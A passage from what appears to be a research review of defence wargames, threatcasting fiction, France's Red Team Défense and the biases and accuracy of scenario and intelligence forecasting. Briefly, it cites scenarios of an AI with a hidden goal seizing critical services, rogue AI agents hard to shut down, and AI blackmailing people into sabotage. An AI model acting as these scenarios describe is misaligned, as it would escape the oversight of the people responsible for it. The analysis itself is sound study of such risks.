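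None of the three studies had human players in the same games, so they cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. They are more useful as tests of AI advisers, because a deadline or a restated goal might change the advice a model gives a ministry in a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test such models, and argues that no game run with them should inform policy without an auditable safety case. One worry is that when models are both players and umpires, their output determines both what a player attempts and what happens next.

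Defense One (2025) warns that replacing some human players with AI may teach organisers more about how people treat machines than about the conflict. In a game at George Mason University, for example, Americans playing China were more willing to move aggressively against an AI-led National Security Council, which seemed to be trying to minimise confrontation (National Security Institute, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). The institute acknowledges that mirror-imaging may also have influenced the players.

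Simulated players could still help with the shortage of human games if organisers use them beforehand. A thousand cheap runs might show that one version of a scenario always ends the same way, or that a rule makes no sense. The organisers could then spend their limited time with experts on the versions whose outcomes seem most open. Evidence about how people behave would still come from the human games.

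### What is public about recent defence games

At a CSIS tabletop exercise in July 2026, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers of a cyber conflict exercise thought Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open war. The same month, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed the Naval War College's first conference on AI in wargaming and a Marine Corps tournament in which people played against AI.

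These events concern cyberattacks or the use of AI as a wargaming tool. Much less is public about defence ministries' own games on AGI or loss of control. Ministries may have run some in secret, as they often do with games about real plans and weaknesses. Even if Harrigan's proposed amendment became law, outsiders might see only the unclassified exercises on AGI that it calls for.

Secrecy also makes the public games a poor sample of all the games played. A think tank that wants Congress to spend more on cyberdefence has a reason to publicise a game in which the defences fail, while a ministry has a reason to hide one that exposes a weakness in its plans. Without revealing those plans, ministries could publish, for example, how many games on advanced AI they held each year, how many people took part and whether language models played any of the roles.

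## Science fiction and threatcasting for defence ministries

Defence ministries publish little about their wargames on advanced AI, but some have commissioned and published science fiction about future wars. A US Army research institute asks officers, engineers and academics to write short stories about threats. The French defence ministry hired professional novelists and illustrators.

Armed forces have a particular reason to try fiction. In *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire*, a briefing for the French institute Ifri, Fayet and Férey (2023) point out that officers share much the same training and depend on their superiors' ratings for promotion, which discourages criticism. They cite an American study in which the senior officers with the best ratings were the least inclined to try new ideas at work. Novelists don't depend on such ratings, and an officer who writes a story can raise an awkward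 possibility without claiming that it is true.

### How threatcasting works

The Threatcasting Lab is a joint venture of Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. According to the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), the lab brought together 25 people from government, the armed forces, universities and industry for an early workshop in August 2016 to imagine the threats of 2026. The workshop's report, *A Widening Attack Plain*, describes how criminals or hostile states might use AI to watch for weaknesses, such as an opening left by an unrelated protest hack.

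A second workshop dealt with weaponised AI. Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues (2017), in *The New Dogs of War*, describe the method, which has five main steps:

1. Experts brief the participants on social, technical and economic trends.
2. Small groups write stories set ten years ahead, each about "a person in a place doing a thing".
3. The groups backcast from the threat in each story, looking for ways to disrupt it, limit the damage or recover afterwards. They consider what people should do now and over the next three years.
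4. They identify "flags", events that would warn of the threat's approach.
5. The lab's staff compare all the stories and look for patterns.

One of the published stories, "The Edge of Nothing", is about Harriet Downs, who programs AI trading systems at a bank. A stranger on a train shows her a compromising video of herself. He wants her to insert code that will make the systems sell millions of shares at once, so that his friends can profit from the crash.

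A planner can work back through this plot and look for points where it could be stopped. The bank could require a second person to approve every change to its trading code, and let blackmailed employees report a threat without losing their jobs. If the code ran anyway, the stock exchange could suspend trading. A flag might be a rise in blackmail attempts against programmers at banks. A planner would not have arrived at any of these measures from a general warning that criminals may misuse AI.

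### Weaponised AI in 2027

The second workshop took place in May 2017, with 47 participants from organisations such as the US Army, the Secret Service, Lockheed Martin and several universities. The lab mainly wants practitioners, who know how to disrupt a threat in their own field, but also includes a few professional futurists and young people. In two days the participants produced 22 stories set in 2027, from which the lab's staff identified three threats.

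| Threat | How it works | Example from the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and coercion | AI combines social media, medical records and camera footage to find people whom an attacker can blackmail | Activists force an Air Force officer to delete their records by threatening to reveal his medical history |
| AI weapons factories | A state or group develops AI weapons behind an ordinary research project | American researchers accept a small country's money to build an AI system against climate change, without knowing that it is meant as a weapon |
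| Careless destabilisation | Job losses, faulty systems and collapsing trust weaken a country | Babies in Nigeria die because of a flaw in the AI doctors that everyone trusted |

The case for the first threat is the strongest. Johnson and colleagues observed that public debate focused on superintelligence and killer robots, while few academics were studying simpler systems that could pick out targets for blackmail. They also suggested that an AI system might eventually do the blackmailing itself and demand an act of sabotage instead of the money that criminals demand today. The third threat is too broad to be much use as a warning, since almost any harm from AI would fit it.

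The second threat exposed a weakness in the method. Intelligence agencies can look for a nuclear weapons programme by tracking plutonium, centrifuges and physicists. Johnson and colleagues found no equivalent list for AI weapons, because a computer game studio uses much the same people and equipment. Threatcasting is supposed to produce warning signs, but here the organisers had to recommend further research instead. But they also proposed debating whether companies should register the hardware that runs AI, which would provide one such sign. A register would be more useful now that the leading models depend on scarce chips and huge data centres, although somebody who adapts a downloaded model still leaves little trace.

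The patterns across the stories are weaker evidence than the number of stories suggests, because the groups did not reach their ideas independently. Every group had the same six expert briefings, including one on intelligence gathering and one on losing control of AI. In many of the stories, the attackers worked slowly and in secret, and it was almost always a human who noticed them. This led Johnson and colleagues to ask whether quick cyberattacks would still be possible in 2027. But a story about one person needs something for that person to discover, so the format alone could explain both patterns.

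They also conclude that the United States must be first to build "true" AI, because even a week's lead would give a rival a significant advantage. Stories about blackmailed programmers and unreliable medical software do not support this claim, which probably reflects what the organisers already believed.

Most of their recommendations for government are to "explore" an idea, such as an international body to prevent the weaponisation of AI. A few are more concrete, such as having people carry out spot checks at ports that rely on AI for security. The report came out four months after the workshop, too early to record any change in policy. The Threatcasting Lab has since announced graphic novellas to train soldiers and their families about cyber threats.

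### Red Team Défense

France's Defence Innovation Agency announced its own programme in the summer of 2019. The agency planned to hire four or five writers who would imagine themselves as terrorists or hostile states, and to keep their work highly confidential to avoid inspiring real adversaries, according to ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats*. Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l'appel public à la concurrence* reports that the call for bids asked for "futuristic and disruptive" scenarios. The team had about ten authors, screenwriters and illustrators by the time it presented its first work in December 2020, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

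This is a loose use of "red team", because the writers did not set out to refute a particular official belief. Fayet and Férey note that some critics found the name confusing. The team's creators replied that they wanted to extend the concept. In their view, fiction draws on people's feelings and so helps them imagine a danger and question their habits of thought.

The writers, called the Red Team, worked with a Blue Team from the ministry and a Purple Team of academics. A White Team gave scientific advice and a Black Team coordinated the project. Université PSL in Paris recruited the writers and ran the programme under contract. The university's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* reports that more than 50 scientists and other experts took part over three seasons. Each scenario had to cover strategy, the conduct of a campaign and the fighting itself, so a writer who invented a weapon also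 had to consider how soldiers would respond to it. The ministry and the university have described who advised the writers, but not who chose the subjects or which ideas were rejected.

The scenarios are set between 2030 and 2060. In one published scenario, according to Université PSL, the armed forces have to contain a "green Chernobyl" that grows more threatening every day. None of the scenarios that the university describes in detail has an AI system as the enemy. The closest is "Facing the Hydra", in which an implant gives people new skills instantly. A hostile force uses it to turn willing civilians, including children and the elderly, into soldiers who communicate directly with one another. The French army then has to fight an opponent that can replace every loss. Autonomous weapons could pose a similar problem, because an army can copy the same software into every new drone.

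The programme classified some of its scenarios, and the public ones do not name any existing country as the adversary. Fayet and Férey think this omission made the public scenarios harder for officials to use, and the classified ones may well have been more useful. The French defence ministry says the programme helped guide its work on innovation and strategic anticipation, but gives no example that outsiders could check.

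The last public scenarios appeared on 29 June 2023. The ministry described this as the end of an exploratory phase and promised a permanent version. In the same document, it listed writing plausible scenarios as one planned use of generative AI. If language models write scenarios as uniformly as they played the Stanford wargame, the ministry will lose the originality it hired novelists to provide.

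The permanent version, RADAR, belongs to the ministry's armaments directorate. Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) announced RADAR's first event, held in Paris that November. Students, engineers, executives and people from the arts were to work through "France Fiction 2034", a dystopian crisis scenario, identify the country's present weaknesses and propose remedies. Experts would then assess the results. The programme still employs authors and illustrators, and its book *Menaces 2035* (2025) covers new biological weapons, political polarisation and manipulation of the climate.

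RADAR's horizon of about ten years may solve a problem that Fayet and Férey found with the original programme. Some officials thought its scenarios were too distant and could not see how the world would get there from the present. The Red Team had left out the intermediate steps on purpose, to encourage more radical ideas.

### Effects on officials and the public

The programme's admirers inside the ministry valued it because it disturbed people. One official told Fayet and Férey that it had opened the hierarchy's "chakras", and others credited it with drawing attention to environmental threats and to attacks on how people think. But Fayet and Férey found that the scenarios had not spread through the ministry as a whole, and they recommended adapting them for the offices that plan and buy equipment.

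The French national audit court later examined the ministry's foresight work from 2017 to 2024, largely leaving out nuclear deterrence and support services. According to Theatrum Belli's summary, *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, the Red Team cost €5.83 million and RADAR €2.61 million. The court accepted that both made people more aware of improbable events, but found their impact hard to measure and wanted some of the money to go to research. A 2023 plan to revive French strategic research called for an extra €10 million over four years, compared with the €8.44 million spent on the two programmes, and the ministry had begun only eight of the plan's 23 measures.

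The court also listed events that surprised France despite the ministry's large output of foresight work, including the spread of small armed drones and the full-scale war in Ukraine. This criticism applies to the ministry's foresight in general and doesn't show that the fiction writers did worse than anyone else. The court recommended a regular long-range assessment and cited *Global Trends*, a series the American government has now ended, as one model.

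The effect of such stories is also hard to measure. Michaud (2025) argues in *The French army's Red Team program* that they are meant to prevent the dangers they describe, so if an imagined war never happens, the story may have helped prevent it or may have been a fantasy. A ministry could still test whether the stories affect planning by giving some planning teams a story and others a plain memo with the same facts, then having judges compare the plans without knowing which team wrote which. No such trial of either programme appears to be public.

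The political scientist Eric Sangar is more worried about the effect on the public. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), he examines "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", in which people retreat into isolated digital communities called "safe spheres", each with its own version of reality. Civilian institutions can do nothing about it, so the army dismantles the spheres and reunites the nation. Sangar argues that such plots present the army as the only body able to save the country, which makes it easier to accept soldiers taking on civilian powers. The collected scenarios of the first season became a bestseller, and the involvement of scientists made them look like serious forecasts.

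Sangar's reading of that plot is persuasive, but he doesn't measure what readers believed before and after reading. A defence ministry that commissions war stories will also tend to get stories in which soldiers matter, whatever its political intentions. The ministry could easily remedy this by asking for a second ending in which courts, schools or elected politicians deal with the crisis.

Sangar also reports that some journalists said the scenarios seemed close to current events. This suggests that readers may mistake a vivid story for a likely one, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. Fayet and Férey say these methods should reduce biases, including the habit of overrating the scenarios with the largest consequences. Fiction could easily make this habit worse, since novelists look for large consequences.

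### Official method and ordinary storytelling

Threatcasting fiction can read just like other science fiction. Both may follow one character through a single chain of events, with no probability attached, and so may AI forecasts written outside government. The work done before and after the writing can make a threatcasting story more useful to planners, but official backing doesn't make it more accurate.

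| | *The New Dogs of War* | Red Team Défense | RADAR's first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and selection | Participants wrote 22 stories, and the lab's staff grouped them by theme | Professional writers produced the scenarios; the reasons for choosing them are not public | Participants worked on one scenario prepared for them |
| Review | The lab's staff looked for existing research that supported each threat | Scientists and military experts advised throughout | Experts gave their opinion of the participants' work |
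| Link to the present | Backcasting to actions for the next few years | Left out on purpose | A search for present weaknesses and remedies |
| Warning signs | Part of the method, but missing for AI weapons factories | No route from the present on which to place them | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Scientists can remove an impossible weapon from a story, but the story may still be extremely unlikely. Backcasting gives officials actions to take, but it can also produce sensible precautions against an event that was never going to happen. Of these safeguards, only warning signs let a ministry compare the story with events as time passes, and they were the hardest part of threatcasting to produce for AI. Writing 22 stories also helps keep readers from fixing on one future, as long as they read more than one.

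## Biases found in scenario, red-team and wargame methods

Psychologists have measured professional forecasters' tendency to mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Researchers have also run experiments on devil's advocates and on one widely taught structured technique. They have tested wargames much less, so most claims about bias in wargames come from the people who design, pay for and play them.

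### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations that year. The second answer should be no higher than the first, because the superpowers might also suspend relations for some other reason. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

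A story about oil had a similar but smaller effect. Forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Adding a cause makes a story more coherent, so people judge it more probable.

Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to the crisis that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. The two figures can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Either way, the probability a minister receives will depend on how detailed a scenario the analyst heard before estimating it.

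The wording of the question matters too. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked students about percentages in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. An official could imagine 100 versions of the next decade and count those in which an AI system escapes control, but nobody could check that count as they could a survey.

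GO-Science's Take-Off scenario could lead readers to overestimate the probability of its outcome, because it describes step by step how automated research, a hidden goal and an arms race lead to an AI system gaining control of critical services. This bias has been measured in forecasters but is only suspected in readers of Take-Off, because no published test has compared their estimates with those of people who read a one-line description. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

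### Four futures that add up to 140%

Using several scenarios keeps any single story from dominating, but it can cause an unpacking effect, in which people judge an outcome more probable when it is broken into detailed possibilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect among political experts in research he published in 2005. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* explains that he had them consider several alternative scenarios before they began their analysis, to make them more open-minded. The experts found something plausible in each scenario and raised its probability, until their totals exceeded 100%.

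The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. This openness normally helps them respond to evidence, but it may also make them easier to persuade with a good story. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised foxes, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with only 19% for hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea.

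Suppose an analyst reads about four AI futures for 2032, one at a time, and gives each a probability. The futures combine slow or fast progress with narrow or wide access to the strongest systems. Their definitions leave no gaps or overlaps, so exactly one must come true. The last column shows the probabilities the analyst would have given if the stories hadn't distorted their judgment.

| Future | Judged one at a time | After correction | Undistorted belief |
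|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, narrow access | 45% | 32% | 40% |
| Slow progress, wide access | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Fast progress, narrow access | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Fast progress, wide access | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Total | 140% | 100% | 100% |

The usual correction divides each probability by the total:

Corrected pᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

For the third future, this gives 0.40 / 1.40 ≈ 0.29. If a defence programme were worth its cost only when that future had at least a one-in-three chance of happening, the ministry would buy it based on the original figure but reject it based on the corrected one.

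Division shrinks every figure by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so it can't correct for some stories misleading the analyst more than others. Here the two fast futures made better stories, so the analyst roughly doubled their probabilities and barely raised the others. After division, fast progress with narrow access still ranks second, at 29%, when it should rank third, at 20%.

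Dividing the probabilities by their total also cannot add a future that the set left out. If the four definitions did have a gap, and the analyst gave 15% to "something else", the listed futures would have to share the remaining 85%, and the third would fall to about 24%. The 15% would be a guess, and probably too low, because nobody has written a story to make "something else" seem plausible. Where scenarios overlap, the division creates an error. Policy Horizons Canada's four societies could all exist in one country, so probabilities that add up to 140% might be reasonable.

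Preventing the excess is safer than removing it afterwards. The analyst could first divide 100% between slow and fast progress, then divide each share between narrow and wide access. The total then can't exceed 100%, though either division may still be wrong.

Defenders of scenarios have evidence that training can help. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament whose organisers taught some participants to develop scenarios and others to reason about probabilities. The scenario course covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, and taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins considers it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome biases improved their decisions. Tetlock's experts may have gone wrong because their probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%, rather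 than because they considered alternatives, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

Considering alternatives can also reduce overconfidence. In a 1980 experiment, people who had to write down a reason their answer might be wrong judged their chances of being right more realistically. Writing one reason against a belief may help more than writing four detailed scenarios, because it lowers confidence in that belief without making an alternative too compelling.

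Officials who use GO-Science's scenarios work through several detailed futures without assigning them probabilities, which can produce an unpacking effect. The 2023 set had no benign future, so the effect could have made only troubling futures seem more likely. This too is a suspicion, because GO-Science has not reported what officials thought before and after an exercise.

### A technique that made analysts forget the obvious

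Intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques partly to control errors like these. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help choose between them, so the analyst sets it aside. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future signs that would confirm or refute it.

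Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half the analysts, trained them in ACH for half a day and told them to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of information about him. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The right answer was the tribe with 30%, which had a 46% probability given its size and the evidence.

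| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 whose working allowed a check |

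Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more careful about their evidence and assumptions, but most of them ignored how common each tribe was, even though they had been given this information. The technique has no step for using it. Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

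Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The study was also too small to settle whether ACH affects accuracy. The published counts imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Other evidence makes a large benefit less likely. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities analysts gave in the same experiment and found the untrained group slightly more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of doubtful reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for ACH.

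A simple calculation helped more than the technique did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. Agencies could do the same with AI forecasts if the forecasters gave numbers for the same clearly defined events.

Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but their problem didn't test one of ACH's main purposes, which is to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The instructions named all four tribes, and almost everyone in both groups considered them all. In a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency, it might be useful to have a rogue AI agent on the list of suspects even if analysts weighed the suspects badly.

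Welton Chang and other critics object more broadly that correcting one bias can produce its opposite. For example, analysts who learn to fear overconfidence may become underconfident and give policymakers forecasts too vague to use. In the ACH experiment, analysts who were supposed to stop clinging to prior beliefs also discarded useful prior information. This is consistent with the objection, but the experiment didn't test whether overcorrection was the cause. Among the AI exercises, the Ottawa workshop may have overcorrected. Its organisers preferred extreme scenarios because governments neglect them, and they had no way to tell when they had corrected enough.

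Gustafson defends such techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that they force analysts to explain their reasoning and challenge their assumptions. The experiment supports the claim about assumptions but gives less support to the claim about reasoning, since nine trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their written working. RAND's preliminary review of a limited sample of American intelligence reports found that those using the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. That breadth helps anyone preparing for advanced AI, even if it does not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate.

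Dhami and colleagues also point to simpler methods that have better evidence. When people imagined how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way, they became less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. A training game that gave players feedback on their biases had effects that lasted at least two months. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*, think agencies could substantially improve their judgements by changing how they try to correct them.

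### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

A devil's advocate is supposed to make a group reconsider, but the group knows the advocate is playing a part. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters and describes the work in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Nemeth's team had secretly programmed the messages each participant saw. In some groups everyone favoured a low sum. In others one member argued for a high sum, using the same arguments either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

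Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The exercise therefore seems to have strengthened the belief it was meant to test.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, some knew that the advocate believed it, and some did not know the advocate's opinion. After eight rounds of discussion on a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even the one who believed the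 assigned argument, so being asked to play the role was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone they have no hope of persuading. American intelligence officials had raised much the same concern in the 1970s. But both experiments used typed scripts, whereas a skilled advocate in the room could answer objections. They also measured thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of judgements about a foreign government or a new technology.

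*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports a more favourable result. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, a task in which people often keep investing in a failing choice. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups whose members had started with different preferences. An assigned critic may therefore help people voice disagreements they already have, and help less when everyone agrees.

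Callard, in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, offers another defence of formal devil's advocates. Members of a group often have more reason to get along than to find the truth, so the group tends to settle on the easiest conclusion. A formal advocate can put the opposing case even if nobody believes it. Sincere dissent may take a long time to appear, especially where critics depend on their superiors for promotion, as in the armed forces.

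The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and sincere dissent. It created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished the traditional post in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. An agency could similarly recruit outsiders who hold the unpopular view, though it would risk forming a panel as one-sided as Team B's on Soviet objectives.

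Michael Vermeer's team at RAND met the conditions of Nemeth's experiments when it played devil's advocate against its own belief that AI could not exterminate humanity. The team may have kept its hypothesis because the evidence against it was inadequate, or because searching for counterarguments that nobody believed made the team more confident in its original view. Nemeth measured small groups facing one assigned critic, so applying her results to a research team, or to red teams in general, is a plausible guess. RAND could test it by giving the same question to people who already think extinction is a serious risk.

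### What practitioners told the auditors about wargames

The fullest review of the Pentagon's wargames is *Defense Analysis* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. GAO's auditors observed two large games and gathered documents and interviews from more than 50 organisations. Officials and contractors acknowledged that wargames are somewhat vulnerable to bias. For example, a designer can build a game likely to reach a foregone conclusion, or use unrealistic assumptions that skew the result.

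This evidence is testimony from people who run wargames for a living. The auditors did not run the same game under two designers to see how much the outcome changed, but these practitioners had little reason to exaggerate the problems they described.

Some of these problems would be worse in a game about advanced AI. One official recalled an outside research centre that knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge the results of players' moves properly. Experts on those capabilities existed elsewhere, but nobody has experience of what an uncontrolled AGI can do. Several organisations also struggled to find qualified people to play the adversary. They mostly borrow players from intelligence agencies, which have specialists on China but none on how a rogue AI would behave. Umpires and players in a game about advanced AI would therefore have to use the designer's assumptions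 or their own.

A small number of runs makes the results less certain. All four Robot Insurgency groups agreed that the government could hardly shut down dangerous machines, but players in the same room influence one another. If each group therefore counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for how often similar groups would agree is 40% to 100%. More runs would narrow that range but would not remove any bias the groups share, such as one from RAND's choice of participants.

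Facilitators and note-takers may also influence the result. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* quotes the game designer Becca Wasser, who observes that participants in the same game take away different lessons. In RAND's AGI exercises, this influence is only suspected, but RAND could measure it fairly easily by having two teams take notes separately on the same session or by assigning facilitators to groups at random.

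Officials' main defence is to avoid relying on a wargame alone. They told GAO that games are not predictive and that no single game should justify a major decision. They prefer to run games in series and combine them with exercises, computer models and other research. For instance, a 200-plus-participant Navy game on supplying forces in the Pacific was the second of three, and its designers used results from earlier games. The game suggested that fairly low-cost investments in flexibility could make supplies more resilient, which other methods can check.

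This defence works only if people can find the earlier games. The Pentagon's central repository was incomplete, organisations did not have to contribute to it, and some wargaming officials didn't know it existed. As a result, nobody could easily compare all the games on one adversary to see whether different designers reached different conclusions. A practitioner writing in War on the Rocks, a defence website, complained that five years after Pentagon leaders had called for more wargaming, the department still did not know whether its games worked.

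### Sponsors and the answers they want

The organisation that pays for a wargame usually has an interest in its result. Officials told GAO that contractors have a financial incentive to please a sponsor who may hire them again. Staff at one military command who took part in a game run by an aerospace company wondered whether the company was using it to recommend systems it sold. The Pentagon's own wargamers can also be under pressure, because an unflattering result may embarrass their superiors.

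Some safeguards make it harder for sponsors to demand a particular answer. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, contractors told the auditors that they separate wargaming from their sales business, and staff at the Naval War College do not report to the officials who sponsor their games. But like RAND's policy on its donors, these safeguards do not cover the choice of question, so a ministry that asks how to adopt AI faster will probably hear little about whether it should slow down.

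*The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that institutional and personal bias influence the reports many wargames produce. It recommends a single centre to coordinate wargames. That would make gaps and duplicated work easier to spot, but it would also give one office more power over which games take place. A central office is also easier to close, as the dispute over the 2025 draft of *Global Trends* illustrates.

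Of the AI cases, the companies' own rehearsals of public revolt are the most clearly open to sponsor bias, because the same organisation chooses the scenario, pays for the exercise and decides what to publish. GO-Science's advisers from AI companies and some members of the Pentagon's new steering committee also have interests at stake. There is no public evidence that money or position changed a finding in any of these cases. A sponsor could make such influence easier to detect by publishing the question, the scenario and the planned measures before an exercise begins, and by letting a critic run a second version.

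The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and, according to GAO, has carried out three, on training and qualifications for wargamers in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The seven still open include the two most directly about sponsorship, under which the Pentagon would assess the risks of its internal and external wargame providers and act on the findings. The Pentagon had promised an independent assessment by the National Defense University, but had given GAO no update by December 2025.

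## How accurate intelligence and defence forecasts have been

Experiments on bias show how analysts can go wrong, but not how often their forecasts come true. Most intelligence agencies do not know how often theirs do, because they seldom compare forecasts with outcomes. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which later wrote the AI Risk Inventory, is a partial exception. Analysts in its Middle East and Africa Division assigned numerical probabilities to their forecasts for years, and Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared those probabilities with what happened.

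### A Canadian scorecard

The division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were explanations of events or conditional forecasts. The analysts gave most of the unconditional forecasts a probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, which appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had occurred, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts that lacked a numerical probability or a clear outcome, along with a few others, which left 1,514.

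The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score of someone who gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred. Discrimination is how much the analysts improved on that score by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that were too high or too low. Discrimination was 0.182 and uncertainty was 0.240, so the analysts removed 76% of the uncertainty. The best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research removed about 20%, but they answered different questions.

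Most of the remaining miscalibration came from underconfidence. Changing every 75% forecast to 90% and every 25% forecast to 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, would have reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Their training may have contributed, since *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* reports that agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but virtually ignore underconfidence.

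This correction would be risky for warnings about advanced AI because it turns 10% into zero. That improves average accuracy over hundreds of ordinary forecasts, but it would remove a one-in-ten warning of a catastrophe. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it.

The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some of the questions look easy. For example, they gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. But *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found similar calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", and no sign that the analysts succeeded mainly because their topics were easy. A bigger limitation is that the 2014 study covered only one part of the world and events no more than about a year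 away.

### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The American intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports on this market. The reports gave no percentages, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcomes, and those estimated from the reports were 42 points away.

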